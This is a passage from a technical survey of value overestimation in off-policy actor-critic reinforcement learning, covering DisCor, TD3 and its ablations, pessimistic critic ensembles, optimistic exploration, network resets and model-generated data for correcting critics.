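Kumar and colleagues' remedy, DisCor (short for distribution correction), leaves the targets alone and changes how much each transition counts. It trains a second network, Δ, to estimate how much error has accumulated in the critic's prediction for each state and action. The training target for Δ is

| Q(s, a) − y | + γΔ(s′, a′)

where y is the critic's own one-step target. Like the sum in Fujimoto and colleagues' identity, this adds up discounted temporal-difference errors, but it uses their absolute sizes, so errors of opposite sign can't cancel. The critic's loss then gives each transition a weight proportional to

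exp(−γΔ(s′, a′)/τ)

The temperature τ controls how strongly the weights differ, and the algorithm adjusts it to the average estimated error.

In the two-state example, suppose Δ correctly estimates an error of 9 at Y, and τ is 4. The transition from X to Y gets a weight of exp(−0.9 × 9/4), or about 0.13, while the transition out of Y gets a weight of 1 because it ends the episode. The critic therefore learns mostly from the measured reward at Y, and the transition from X regains weight as the estimated error at Y falls. In the deep trees of the theorem, the same mechanism corrects the leaves first and then one level after another. Kumar and colleagues find that the number of rounds therefore grows only polynomially with depth.

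But Δ also learns from its own predictions. If the program never visits Y, it measures no discrepancy there, and Δ may underestimate the critic's error. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the method can only reweight transitions the program has collected. In the gridworlds, DisCor generally did better than ordinary replay, and a version that used the true errors instead of Δ did somewhat better still.

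They then added DisCor to SAC, the actor-critic method with a stochastic actor. Their version of SAC already used the lower of two critics' predictions to limit overestimation. The results varied with the type of task:

| Tasks | Result with DisCor, compared with SAC alone |
|---|---|
| Six robot-arm tasks, learned separately | Higher final success or faster learning on most |
| Ten robot-arm tasks, learned together | 50 per cent higher success rate; progress on 7 tasks rather than 3 after 500,000 steps |
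| Fifty robot-arm tasks, learned together | Continued learning during a plateau of about 4 million steps for SAC |
| Standard simulated robots | Roughly equal overall; better on Walker2d, worse on the four-legged Ant |
| The same robots with noise added to the rewards | Slightly faster learning and better performance |

Each of these experiments used four random seeds. They measured success and reward rather than the critic's error, because the correct values are unknown for the simulated robots. The gains are consistent with better error correction, but reweighting could also have helped in other ways, such as by changing how much each of the ten tasks contributed to training.

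On the Atari game Breakout, three-step targets, which include a few more measured rewards, did not match DisCor's reweighting. After 60 million steps, DQN averaged 37 points with three-step targets, 175 with DisCor, and 47 with both. On Pong, the three versions scored 17, 17 and 19.

### From gridworlds to continuous control

The gridworld results are stronger in one respect because the critic failed even when given every transition. A robot's buffer also doesn't cover most possible actions, which adds the errors that passive agents showed in the tandem experiments. But in many continuous-control tasks, frequent rewards and discounting limit how far errors can spread. The nearly equal results on the standard robots suggest that accumulated target error was not SAC's main limitation there.

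A more accurate critic also doesn't always produce a better policy sooner. In *Regret Minimization Experience Replay in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2021) constructed a task with five states in a row. In most of them, turning left gives a reward of 2 and ends the episode, while turning right gives a reward of 1 and continues it. The best policy keeps turning right, for a total reward of 5.

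DisCor gives more weight to the left turns because their targets contain no prediction. In the experiment, its value estimates became more accurate than those of unweighted training, but it took longer to reach the best policy. Liu and colleagues conclude that the weights should also reflect how likely the current policy is to visit a transition, which DisCor's do not. Two algorithms they built on this principle outperformed earlier weighting methods on simulated robots, robot-arm tasks and Atari games.

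Accumulated error seems to matter more in long tasks with sparse rewards. Park and colleagues trained a variant of SAC on fixed datasets of up to a billion transitions from robot tasks such as moving several cubes or steering a humanoid through a maze. Replacing one-step targets with n-step targets in the same network substantially improved results on many of the tasks, while adding more data with one-step targets often did not. But the policy never acted during training, so the experiment can't show whether the policy's own rollouts would have corrected the critic.

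Xu and colleagues let their agents act for a million steps after a million updates on stored data. Their algorithm, HQL, extends a target through a stored action only if the critic rates that action at least as highly as the best of several sampled alternatives. In the robot tasks, 77 per cent of its targets stayed at one step. By the end, HQL succeeded in 74 per cent of attempts on average, compared with 49 per cent for the best method with conventional targets, which used eight steps. A million steps of new experience had not closed the gap, even though all the methods used the same critic architecture and chose actions in the same way.

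Most of these agents picked the best of several sampled actions instead of training an actor on the critic's slope. In one other comparison, the agent moved its sampled actions a few steps along the slope, which is closer to what DDPG's actor learns to do. When this agent controlled a four-legged robot crossing a giant maze, its success rate after the online phase was 28 per cent with its usual one-step critic and 90 per cent with HQL's. But HQL relies on the critic's ranking of actions, so a stored action that the critic overrates can still pass HQL's test and extend a target that HQL should have cut short.

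## What TD3 changes and what its results show

TD3 (twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient) reduces overestimation without measuring any more of the return than DDPG does. Fujimoto and colleagues proposed it in the same paper in which they measured DDPG's bias. TD3 keeps DDPG's replay buffer, one-step targets and pathwise gradient. It adds a second critic and uses the lower of the two predictions in the target, adds noise to the action in the target, and updates the actor half as often as the critics. The target becomes

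y = r + γ × min( Q₁′(s′, ã), Q₂′(s′, ã) ), with ã = μ′(s′) + ε

Here Q₁′, Q₂′ and μ′ are slowly updated target copies of the two critics and the actor, and ε is the noise. Both critics train towards the same y, while the actor follows the gradient of Q₁ alone.

### Two earlier remedies

The second critic comes from Double Q-learning, which chooses the next action with one set of estimates and evaluates it with another. In the earlier example of ten actions that are all worth 0, the highest of the ten noisy predictions is 1.54 too high on average. If a second, independent set of predictions is used to evaluate the chosen action, the error averages zero because the choice did not depend on that set.

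Double DQN, which the Atari agents in the tandem experiments used, gets its second set of estimates cheaply, from the target network. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes this as only a partial remedy for maximisation bias. The actor-critic equivalent takes the next action from the current actor instead of the target actor:

y = r + γQ′(s′, μ(s′))

Fujimoto and colleagues found that this version overestimated about as much as DDPG. They attribute this to the actor changing slowly, which leaves the current and target networks too similar to give independent estimates. They used τ = 0.005, at which a target network absorbs more than 99 per cent of a lasting change in the critic within 1,000 updates, so if the actor has been following an error for thousands of updates, both networks contain it.

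The actor-critic form of Double Q-learning trains two actors and two critics. Each actor follows its own critic, and the other critic evaluates its actions:

y₁ = r + γQ₂′(s′, μ₁(s′))

y₂ = r + γQ₁′(s′, μ₂(s′))

This removed more of the bias, but not all of it. The critics learn from the same buffer, and each one's targets contain the other's predictions, so they share some errors. Suppose the first actor's action is worth 10 and Q₁ predicts 12. An independent critic would predict 10 on average, but Q₂ may predict 11 because it has learned part of the same error. In some states Q₂ may predict 13, which makes the target worse than DDPG's.

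### The lower of two predictions

TD3 prevents that last case by using the lower of the two critics' predictions, so the second critic can never raise the target. If Q₁ predicts 12 and Q₂ predicts 13, the target uses 12, as it would with Q₁ alone. If Q₂ instead predicts 9, the target uses 9. With a reward of 1 and γ = 0.9, the target is then 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1, compared with 11.8 from Q₁ alone. The action is worth 10, so the correct target is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, and TD3's is 0.9 too low.

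Fujimoto and colleagues accept such underestimates because the actor tends to avoid actions with low predicted values, so the error is less likely to spread. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* similarly reasons that underestimation may slow the actor's improvement, but overestimation can push it towards actions that only look good.

The minimum can also be written as

min(Q₁, Q₂) = (Q₁ + Q₂)/2 − |Q₁ − Q₂|/2

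TD3 uses the smaller of its two critics' predictions, which equals their average minus half the difference between them. For predictions of 12 and 9, this is 10.5 − 1.5 = 9. *Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic* (Ciosek, Loftin and colleagues, 2019) points out that half the difference between two numbers is their standard deviation, so TD3 uses the average prediction minus a penalty for disagreement between the critics.

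### Noise and delay

TD3 adds noise to the action used in the target, which is meant to stop the critic from learning from narrow peaks in its own predictions. Suppose every action in the next state is worth 10, but the critic predicts 14 for actions within 0.05 of the actor's choice. DDPG's target uses 14. TD3 draws the noise from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.2 and clips it to between −0.5 and 0.5. The noisy action falls inside the peak about 20 per cent of the time, so the average prediction is about 10.8. If the peak extended more than 0.5 to each side, the noisy action would always fall inside it and the target would still use 14.

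When a narrow peak in value is real, smoothing makes the critic undervalue the action at that peak, because the critic learns the value of a slightly noisy policy instead of the value of taking that action exactly.

TD3 updates the actor and all the target networks once for every two critic updates, which gives the critics more time to fit the data before the actor changes again. If each critic update removes a tenth of the remaining overestimate, an overestimate of 4 falls to 3.24 before the next actor update, instead of 3.6 with only one critic update. Fujimoto and colleagues expected a longer delay to reduce errors further, but they made only one round of critic updates per environment step, so a longer delay would have left the actor undertrained.

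### No new labels

Like DDPG, TD3 takes one noisy action and stores one transition per step. None of TD3's three changes provides the correct labels that adversarial training depends on.

Taking the minimum of the two critics' estimates is a form of pessimism. It lowers the target when the critics disagree, regardless of which is right. If both overestimate an action's value by 4, the minimum removes none of the error. If they disagree because one underestimates a good action, the minimum makes the target less accurate.

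Smoothing resembles training a classifier on random noise, which gave Goodfellow and colleagues' networks little protection against inputs chosen to fool them. It may help a critic more, because DDPG's actor searches for errors less thoroughly than someone attacking a classifier does. But the values of the noisy actions still come from the critic, and smoothing does not check those values against the environment.

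Of TD3's changes, delaying the actor's updates comes closest to adversarial training, because it changes how the actor's search alternates with refitting the critic. But the delay further weakens that search, and the extra critic update helps only if the replay buffer already contains data that contradict the critic's error.

Fujimoto and colleagues prove that a simple version of the method, which uses tables instead of neural networks, converges to the correct values. The proof assumes that the program tries every action in every state infinitely often. Because both critics move towards the same target, the gap between them shrinks at each update. With a learning rate of 0.5, a gap of 4 becomes 2, then 1. Eventually, taking the minimum of their two estimates makes no difference, and the method becomes ordinary Q-learning, which corrects the remaining errors with new data.

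### The ablations

Fujimoto and colleagues tested TD3 on seven simulated control tasks. They trained each version for 1 million steps with 10 random seeds and evaluated it every 5,000 steps over 10 episodes without exploration noise. On four of the tasks, they also removed TD3's changes one at a time and added each change separately to DDPG. The scores below are average total rewards over the last 10 evaluations.

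| Version | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 9,533 | 3,305 | 4,565 | 4,185 |
| TD3 without the minimum | 9,793 | 1,837 | 2,579 | 850 |
| TD3 without the delay | 9,591 | 2,407 | 4,696 | 3,754 |
| TD3 without smoothing | 8,988 | 2,393 | 4,034 | 4,155 |
| TD3 with Double Q-learning instead of the minimum | 9,434 | 1,774 | 3,100 | 2,446 |
| TD3 with Double DQN instead of the minimum | 10,307 | 2,156 | 3,117 | 1,092 |
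| DDPG, original settings | 3,163 | 1,732 | 1,521 | 816 |
| DDPG, re-tuned settings | 8,401 | 1,062 | 2,362 | 564 |
| Re-tuned DDPG plus the minimum | 6,470 | 1,134 | 3,979 | 3,819 |
| Re-tuned DDPG plus the delay | 7,589 | 1,465 | 2,460 | 896 |
| Re-tuned DDPG plus smoothing | 9,023 | 908 | 2,961 | 872 |

Some of the difference between TD3 and the original DDPG comes from re-tuned settings. Fujimoto and colleagues fed the action into the critic's first layer instead of its second, raised the actor's learning rate tenfold, used slightly larger batches and removed a penalty on large critic weights. They also changed the exploration noise and began training with a period of purely exploratory actions. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, these settings alone account for about 82 per cent of the improvement from DDPG to TD3, but on Hopper and Ant they made DDPG worse.

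Taking the minimum of the two critics' estimates matters most on Ant. Without it, TD3 loses 80 per cent of its score there, and adding it to re-tuned DDPG recovers most of TD3's performance. Of the two older remedies, Double DQN does slightly better than no correction, and Double Q-learning falls between Double DQN and TD3, as their remaining bias would suggest.

On HalfCheetah, however, removing the minimum from TD3 does not lower the score, and adding it to re-tuned DDPG lowers the score by about 1,900 points. The Double DQN version scores best on HalfCheetah, though it hardly reduces overestimation. On Hopper, each change does little alone, but TD3 scores far better than any version that lacks one of them.

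Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. In the main comparison, which used each method's best average score during training, TD3's scores had a standard deviation across seeds of 859 on HalfCheetah and 1,000 on Ant. With 10 seeds, the 30 points that smoothing adds on Ant are no evidence that it helps, and even the 431 points from the delay are weak evidence. The loss of more than 3,000 points without the minimum is much too large to dismiss as chance.

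### Does DDPG's lasting bias show that refitting fails?

DDPG kept acting and retraining its critic for a million steps, yet its value estimates stayed above the measured returns. This result alone does not show that new experience cannot correct an exploited critic, or that only a change such as TD3's minimum of two critics' estimates can.

The experiment supports only the conclusion that DDPG's way of refitting the critic did not remove the bias. The replay buffer held the agent's entire history, so by the end only about one transition in each batch of 100 came from the latest 10,000 steps, and its label still relied on the critic's own prediction. A fair test of refitting would fit the critic to complete returns from the current actor's rollouts, but Fujimoto and colleagues did not run that test.

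The bias measurement also averages over states from the buffer. The current actor may no longer visit many of them, so their errors may never have received corrective data. The average can also stay high while the individual errors change. If the critic corrected each overestimate within 20,000 steps but the actor found new ones at the same rate, the average bias would stay roughly constant. An experiment would have to follow individual overrated actions through training to distinguish persistent errors from new ones.

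TD3's results suggest that poor targets were a large part of DDPG's problem on Ant. Using the minimum of two critics' estimates in the target raised the score from 564 to 3,819 without changing the rule for collecting data. But the improved actor also visited different states, which changed the data, so the ablation cannot separate the effect of better targets from the effect of different data.

### The cost of pessimism

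The minimum can replace overestimation with underestimation. *Estimation Error Correction in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic Actor-Critic Methods* treats the two critics' errors as correlated normal variables. If both have mean b, standard deviation σ and correlation ρ, the expected error of the minimum is

b − σ√((1 − ρ)/π)

For b = 0.3 and σ = 1, the minimum of the two critics has a bias of −0.26 if their errors are independent and +0.05 if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. Taking the minimum therefore corrects too much when the critics disagree a lot and too little when they make the same mistakes. Bootstrapping can multiply the underestimate, just as it multiplies an overestimate. If b were 0 instead, with γ = 0.99 and errors that are independent between the critics and redrawn at every backup, the bias would eventually reach about −56.

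The same paper compared TD3's predictions with measured returns over a million training steps. The predictions began too high and later fell below the returns. On Ant the gap kept growing, while on Humanoid it levelled off. To correct this, the paper adds a third critic and uses min(max(Q₁, Q₂), Q₃) in the target. If the critics predict 12, 9 and 11, the target uses 11 instead of 9. In their 2025 work on both kinds of bias, Chen and colleagues describe other corrections, including a mixture of the highest and lowest predictions and an average that gives more weight to high ones.

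The critics' estimates usually differ more for unfamiliar actions than for actions with plenty of data, so the penalty falls mainly on actions the program has not tried. Ciosek and colleagues call the result "pessimistic underexploration".

Suppose a program has often tried action A, which is worth 5, and both critics predict 5. It has never tried action B, which is worth 8, and the critics predict 11 and 4. An actor that maximised the average would choose B, because 7.5 is more than 5, and the program would discover that B is worth 8. An actor that maximises the minimum stays with A, because the lower prediction for B is only 4. It gets 3 less than it could each time, and the critics get no data to correct their estimates of B. If B were worth only 2, staying with A would have avoided getting 3 less by trying B.

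Pessimism can therefore weaken corrective feedback. Ciosek and colleagues' argument applies most directly to SAC, whose actor maximises the minimum of two critics' estimates. TD3's actor follows only the first critic, so pessimism affects it indirectly, through the targets used to train that critic.

Their algorithm, Optimistic Actor-Critic (OAC), uses pessimistic predictions to train the networks and optimistic ones to explore. It scores actions for exploration by

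(Q₁ + Q₂)/2 + β × |Q₁ − Q₂|/2

With OAC's tuned β of 4.66, action B would score 7.5 + 4.66 × 3.5 = 23.8. OAC shifts each exploratory action only a limited distance along this function's slope, so it would reach B only if B were nearby. The critics then train on what the environment returns. Because OAC seeks labels where the critics disagree, it is closer to active learning than TD3 is.

OAC scored 5,033 (±147) on the Humanoid task and SAC scored 4,586 (±117), with four training updates per step and 90 per cent confidence intervals. OAC did somewhat better than SAC on Ant and about the same on Walker2d, while the results on HalfCheetah varied too much to show which was better. When Ciosek and colleagues instead shifted exploration towards high values of the pessimistic estimate, performance fell on Humanoid but changed little or not at all on the other tasks.

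They also looked for underexploration directly by plotting SAC's critic and policy in six states from Ant. In one state, the policy had become concentrated at a peak of the pessimistic estimate. The plots do not include the true values, so the actions at that peak may have been good ones.

*Revisiting Discrete Soft Actor-Critic* (2022) gives more direct evidence that taking the minimum of two critics' estimates can do harm. In a version of SAC for discrete actions, a variant that overestimated values performed much better than the one that used the minimum.

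### Keeping, tuning or dropping the minimum

Other researchers nevertheless soon adopted the minimum of the two critics' estimates. The first version of SAC did not use it, and TD3 beat that version on most tasks. Fujimoto and colleagues note that a later version used it and became competitive with TD3.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Randomized Ensembled Double Q-Learning*, made the amount of pessimism adjustable. Their algorithm, REDQ, trains ten critics with many updates per environment step. For each target, it picks M critics at random and takes the minimum of their estimates, while the actor maximizes the average of all ten. They prove that, if the critics' errors are independent and average zero, the expected bias of a new target falls as M grows and doesn't depend on the total number of critics.

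In the example of ten tied actions with standard normal errors, taking the minimum over M critics before choosing the best action gives a bias of 1.54 for M = 1, about 0.67 for M = 2, about 0.26 for M = 3 and almost exactly zero for M = 4. The right amount of pessimism therefore depends on the problem. In REDQ's experiments on Ant, M = 2 worked best and left a small underestimate for most of training. Larger values of M made the critics underestimate so much that learning became difficult.

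Chen and colleagues also measured how much the bias varied across states and actions. They argue that this variation matters as much as the average bias, because a uniform bias doesn't change which action looks best. On Ant, REDQ's bias was much more uniform than that of SAC with the same number of updates, and REDQ learned significantly faster.

Other methods adjust the penalty during training. *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic* (Nauman, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) tested two of them alongside the plain minimum. One sets the penalty according to the critic's estimated error, and the other chooses the level that earns the most reward. The paper compared 64 versions of SAC on 14 tasks, with 10 seeds per combination. Many versions also included general neural network techniques, such as layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside each layer, and periodic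 resets, which restart the networks from random weights.

In Nauman and colleagues' experiments, layer normalisation reduced overestimation more than the methods designed for that purpose. Adding pessimism to a version that already used normalisation or resets often made it perform worse. Taking the minimum of the two critics' estimates helped on locomotion tasks but considerably worsened performance on robot-arm tasks. Yet overestimation still had the strongest correlation with poor returns on the robot-arm tasks and on most of the locomotion tasks. The results are therefore evidence that pessimism isn't the best remedy for overestimation, but they don't show that overestimation is harmless.

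The success of resets is also evidence about whether refitting works. A reset discards what the critic has learned but keeps the buffer, so the new critic relearns from stored transitions. If its errors are smaller, the old critic had not made full use of the data it had. But a reset also replaces the predictions used in the critic's targets, so the improvement may come partly from breaking the cycle of inflated targets.

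The minimum still seems useful without normalisation. In *FastTD3*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) trained humanoid robots in many parallel simulations and found that taking the minimum of the two critics' estimates generally worked better than averaging them. But they recommend tuning the choice for each task, and each result comes from only three runs. *ADDQ* (2025) adaptively combined single and double estimates. The combination improved on both, but it did much worse than the minimum on simulated robots.

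Some recent work modifies or replaces the minimum. The critics in *D2 Actor Critic* (2025) predict a probability distribution over returns, and the target uses the whole distribution from the critic with the lower average. *Collaborative Weighting with Pessimistic Critic for Mitigating Overestimation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the pessimism adaptive and partly random to preserve exploration. It also cites an opposing view that actor-critic methods perform poorly because their value estimates are not greedy enough. *Moderate Actor-Critic Methods* (2025) replaces the minimum with a target based on an expectile loss, which penalises errors in one direction more than in the other.

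The original TD3 recipe is also still used. *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026) applies it to a simulated underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline, taking the minimum of two critics' estimates, adding clipped noise to the target action, and updating the actor once every two critic updates.

*A Tutorial* (2025) suggests that normalisation and resets could replace pessimism when an agent keeps collecting data. It describes pessimism as often necessary when the dataset is fixed and covers only some actions.

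## Which fresh experience corrects the critic, and how much is needed

An agent adds a transition to its buffer at every step, but many of these transitions may be unrelated to the errors in the critic's targets. Some of the most useful transitions may be ones the current policy will never produce.

### The action missing from an old state

A buffer can cover both an old and a new policy well and still lack the new policy's action in a state that only the old policy reached. For example, if the old policy turned left into state A and the current policy turns right into state B, the program has never tried the action the current actor would take in A.

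The training target for a stored left turn includes the critic's prediction for the untried action in A. If the turn gives no reward, γ is 0.9, and the critic predicts 12 for an action really worth 3, the target is 10.8 when it should be 2.7. If turning right is worth 8, the inflated value makes the actor turn left again, and the new experience reveals the error. If turning right is worth 11, the actor keeps turning right, and more rollouts through B won't test the prediction in A. The error can still harm the agent, because the critic is a single network, and training it towards 10.8 for one action can raise its predictions for others.

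Voelcker and colleagues analysed this gap for a critic that is linear in fixed features, where the gap can make the predictions diverge. For example, suppose a critic with a single weight w predicts w for a stored action and 2w for the current actor's action in the next state. All rewards are zero, so the correct w is 0. With γ = 0.99, the target for the stored action is 1.98w, which is further from zero than the prediction whenever w is not already 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, each update multiplies w by 1.098, so w grows more than 10,000-fold after 100 updates.

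If the program tries the missing action once, receives no reward and the episode ends, the target for that action is 0. Each update on this new transition multiplies w by 0.6. One such update for every five on the old transition is enough to make w shrink, since 1.098⁵ × 0.6 is about 0.96. So a small share of new data can stabilise the critic if it includes the missing action.

The general analysis divides the critic's update into two parts. The first evaluates each past policy on its own data, and Voelcker and colleagues prove that it is stable. The second depends on how the current policy's actions differ from those of the policies that collected the data, and it is not guaranteed to be stable. The critic may still be stable if it generalises well to actions missing from the data.

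### More updates for each new transition

The update-to-data ratio is the number of gradient updates an algorithm makes for each new step of experience. DDPG makes one. A higher ratio is useful when experience is hard to collect, as it is on a real robot, because the networks learn more from each transition. But the extra updates usually train the actor as well as the critic, so the actor can shift further toward actions the critic overestimates before those actions are tried in the environment.

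If an actor moves its action by 0.01 per update, the action moves by 0.01 between new transitions at one update per environment step, and by 0.32 at 32 updates per step. The targets also change faster relative to the data. With τ = 0.005, a target network closes 63 per cent of the gap to the critic in about 200 updates, which take 200 environment steps at the lower ratio and about six at the higher one. An overestimate can therefore enter the targets and spread to earlier states before the program has tried the overrated action more than a few times.

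A higher ratio also helps the critic learn from corrective data already in the buffer. Updating the actor less often than the critic, as TD3 does, keeps some of this benefit and slows the actor's search for errors to exploit. Neither method adds corrective data that the buffer lacks.

### When new data arrive too late

Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested an extreme case with SAC on a simulated four-legged runner. They collected 100 transitions and updated the agent 100,000 times on those alone, then resumed normal training with one update per step. After almost a million new transitions, the agent had still not recovered.

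In a less extreme experiment, an agent with nine updates per step also performed poorly. Nikishin and colleagues gave its buffer to a newly initialised agent with the same settings, and the new agent improved rapidly and approached the best possible performance. They concluded that the failed agent had collected adequate data but could not learn from it. But the new agent also kept acting, so it received corrective feedback on its own errors. Given how badly passive agents did in the tandem experiments, the old buffer might not have been enough without that feedback.

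As a remedy, they reset all of SAC's networks every 200,000 steps but kept the buffer. They compared ratios on ten simulated robot tasks, with ten runs per task. Each score below is the average of the middle half of the runs, and the maximum score is 1,000.

| Updates per step | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 401 |
| 9 | 459 | 628 |
| 32 | 301 | 651 |
| 128 | 149 | 584 |
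| 256 | 39 | 520 |

At one update per step, resets may have lowered the score somewhat, although the confidence intervals overlap. At 32 updates per step, resets more than doubled the score. Without resets, the score fell with each increase in updates per step.

Nikishin and colleagues also reset a related algorithm, DrQ, which learns from camera images. Resetting its critic generally mattered more than resetting its actor, perhaps because only the critic's loss trains the layers that process the images. Emptying the buffer at each reset removed most of the benefit. In one run on a pole-balancing task with rare rewards, an agent without resets made no progress even though about 2 per cent of the episodes in its buffer reached the goal. In another run, the critic's values diverged and did not recover after hundreds of thousands of steps, even though the agent used two critics. In both runs,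 the critic kept training on new data, but this did not repair it.

#### Overfitting or divergence?

Nikishin and colleagues attributed these failures to a "primacy bias", meaning that the agent overfits its early experience and then makes poor use of later experience. Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024) questioned this explanation in *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*. They repeated the experiment on a task in which a robot finger spins an object, collecting 1,000 random transitions and then making 25,000, 50,000 or 100,000 updates on them. The critic's predictions diverged even for the state-action pairs in the buffer, where an overfitted critic should be accurate.

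They suspected that the divergence started with overrated actions outside the data. To test this, they added a penalty during the early updates to keep the actor close to the stored actions. This greatly reduced the divergence but did not eliminate it. The optimiser contributed too. In a version with smoother activation functions, replacing Adam with gradient descent plus momentum almost eliminated the divergence. Replacing it with RMSProp, which like Adam rescales each parameter's step according to the size of recent gradients, made the divergence worse.

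Unlike Nikishin and colleagues, Hussing and colleagues found that agents could recover from this early training, though recovery took longer after more early updates. The two experiments used different tasks and different amounts of early data. In some of the later runs, the critic's features also collapsed into a few independent dimensions, and the agent then had trouble learning at all.

Bootstrapping helps explain why recovery takes so long. Suppose every prediction in a task that never ends is too high by b. Every one-step target is then too high by 0.99b, so even a critic that fits its targets perfectly removes only 1 per cent of the excess before the targets change. If τ is 0.005 and the critic always matches its targets, reducing the excess from 10,000 to 10 takes about 138,000 updates. Each new transition adds one correct reward, but in these tasks a reward is at most 1, far smaller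 than an error of thousands in the next prediction.

#### Limiting the critic's predictions

Hussing and colleagues prevented the divergence by changing the critic's last hidden layer. This layer outputs a list of features x, and the critic's prediction is a weighted sum of them. The modified critic first divides the features by their overall length:

Q = w · x/‖x‖

For example, suppose the critic's weights are 10 and 5 and a familiar action has features 3 and 4. An ordinary critic predicts 10 × 3 + 5 × 4 = 50. If an unfamiliar action has features 300 and 400, it predicts 5,000. Unit-ball normalisation divides each feature vector by its length, so both actions have features 0.6 and 0.8 and a predicted value of 10. No action's prediction can exceed the length of the weight vector, about 11.2, unless training changes the weights.

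After 100,000 early updates, the normalised critic's values had a plausible scale and its agent began learning immediately. Hussing and colleagues then trained agents on 15 tasks with ten random seeds. The normalised agents clearly outperformed plain SAC at both 8 and 32 updates per step. With 8 updates, they did about as well on average as SAC with resets did with 32.

On tasks with a simulated dog, which has many joints to control, SAC with resets did no better than random behaviour. The normalised version learned well with only one update per step. Resets keep the data but do not improve them, so they help little if the agent never earns a meaningful reward before the next reset.

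Training on the lower of two critics' predictions, as SAC already did, was not enough to stop the divergence. On a hopping task, the normalised agent did better with one critic than with two, and better than SAC with resets, but learning with one critic was unstable on some other tasks. Normalisation limits how large predictions can grow but provides no information about which of two actions is better, so an actor can still exploit errors within that limit.

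Some of the remaining problems came from the actor. The normalised agents performed slightly worse with 32 updates per step than with 8, and resetting only the actor recovered a good part of the lost performance. Correcting the critic would not have been enough in these cases.

### Adding the current actor's actions

Voelcker and colleagues tested whether the critic mainly lacks data on the current actor's actions. In their dog-walking test, described earlier, the critic had a higher loss on those actions than on transitions held out from training, even with a normalised network and the minimum of two critics' estimates.

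This comparison used one update per step. At higher ratios of updates to steps, predicted values were compared with the returns the agent earned. The overestimation grew as the ratio rose from 1 to 8 and then 16. The values did not diverge permanently, since new data kept arriving, but severe early overestimates took a long time to fade. The measurements at 8 and 16 show how large the overestimates were, but not whether they were concentrated on untried actions.

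Their algorithm, MAD-TD, supplies the missing actions with the synthetic data mentioned earlier. A learned model predicts what would follow if the current actor's action were taken in a stored state. These generated transitions make up 5 per cent of each training batch of 512, or about 26 per update. At the usual ratio of 8 updates per environment step, that is about 205 per step. The stored states include some that the current policy no longer reaches. In the earlier example, MAD-TD could test the new action in A without turning left.

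With the generated data, the critic's loss on the current actor's actions fell to about the level of its loss on held-out data, again at one update per step. The early overestimation disappeared. On the dog tasks, returns stayed level or improved with more updates per step, but without the generated data they stagnated or fell. Both versions used the model to learn features of the state, so the model's presence alone does not explain the difference.

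#### Which synthetic data help

To test whether the improvement came from training on more varied data, Voelcker and colleagues generated the same 5 per cent with random actions instead of the actor's own. On the dog and humanoid tasks, performance fell almost to the level reached without generated data. In a high-dimensional action space, a random action is unlikely to be close to the one the actor has learned to take.

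A comparison with SynthER, an algorithm that generates additional transitions resembling those in the buffer, suggests the same conclusion. SynthER failed to learn anything useful on most of the dog and humanoid tasks, and its values diverged on the tasks it failed. This comparison is less controlled than the one with random actions, because SynthER also differs from MAD-TD in other ways.

Raising the share of generated data above 5 per cent brought no significant gain on most tasks either, and very high shares lowered performance, apparently because the agent learned to exploit the model. The 5 per cent is not directly comparable with the 10 to 20 per cent of self-generated data that helped passive agents in the tandem experiments, because those data came from the real game and also added new states to the buffer.

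#### Labels from a model

MAD-TD's results show that labels for the right actions help, but its labels come from a model rather than the environment. If the model predicts a reward of 2 for an action that really gives 0, training on that prediction can preserve an overestimate or create a new one. The target also still includes the critic's own prediction for the next state.

Voelcker and colleagues expected the model to be more reliable than the critic because the actor does not search directly for errors in the model's reward and next-state predictions. This protection weakens as the critic's values depend more on the model. The model's quality also mattered. Smaller models gave smaller improvements, although one with 64 units per hidden layer still helped somewhat.

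The model starts from stored states, so it also can't generate the states that the new policy would reach after many steps. On tasks where the agent rarely finds any reward, the main difficulty is exploration, and Voelcker and colleagues do not expect better use of old states to solve it.

Resets added little to MAD-TD when the agent also used the model to plan its actions, but they helped on some tasks when it did not. BRO, a competing algorithm designed for high ratios, performed poorly without resets. Voelcker and colleagues found no evidence of a primacy bias in MAD-TD on these tasks, but they do not rule it out elsewhere, such as in Atari games or when the buffer cannot hold all past data.

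### Accurate values and inaccurate slopes

Even when the critic is retrained on real returns for the current actor's actions, it may not give the actor a useful direction for improvement. Returns train the critic to predict values, but a pathwise actor uses the critic's slope with respect to the action. Learning an accurate slope can take far more data than learning accurate values.

Suppose that a program returns to the same state 100 times and tries actions around the actor's choice, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Each return has noise with a standard deviation of 10. The average return then has a standard error of 10/√100 = 1. If the critic fits a straight line to the returns, the standard error of its slope is

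return noise / (action noise × √samples) = 10/(0.1 × √100) = 10

If the value in this state is about 100, the critic's estimate of it is accurate to within about 1 per cent. But if the true slope is 5, the fitted slope has the wrong sign about 31 per cent of the time. Reducing the slope's standard error to 1 would take 10,000 returns. Trying actions over a range ten times as wide would also reduce it to 1, but a straight line may then no longer describe how the value changes with the action.

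A score-based update from the same 100 returns would be about as noisy, even with an ideal baseline. The advantage of pathwise gradients must therefore come from the critic using other data. A neural network combines these returns with returns from similar states and earlier policies, which reduces noise but can introduce new errors. Bootstrapping also reduces noise. If a one-step target had noise of only 1, the slope's standard error would fall to 1, but the slope would then depend on whether the critic ranked the next states correctly.

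Generated data can also help correct the critic's slopes. If a stored action of 0 has a value of 10 and the model gives a value of 9 for the actor's action of 0.3, the average slope between them is about −3.3. If the critic had predicted that value rises between the two actions, fitting both labels would reverse that average slope. But a label at one action does not determine the slope there, and the network can still fit both values with a steep rise or fall in between.

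#### Compatible critics

Silver and colleagues' compatible critics address the slope directly. In the case of one actor parameter and one action, let m(s) be the change in the action when the parameter changes slightly, and let g(s) be the true slope of the value. A compatible critic has the slope m(s)w at the actor's action, where w is chosen to minimise

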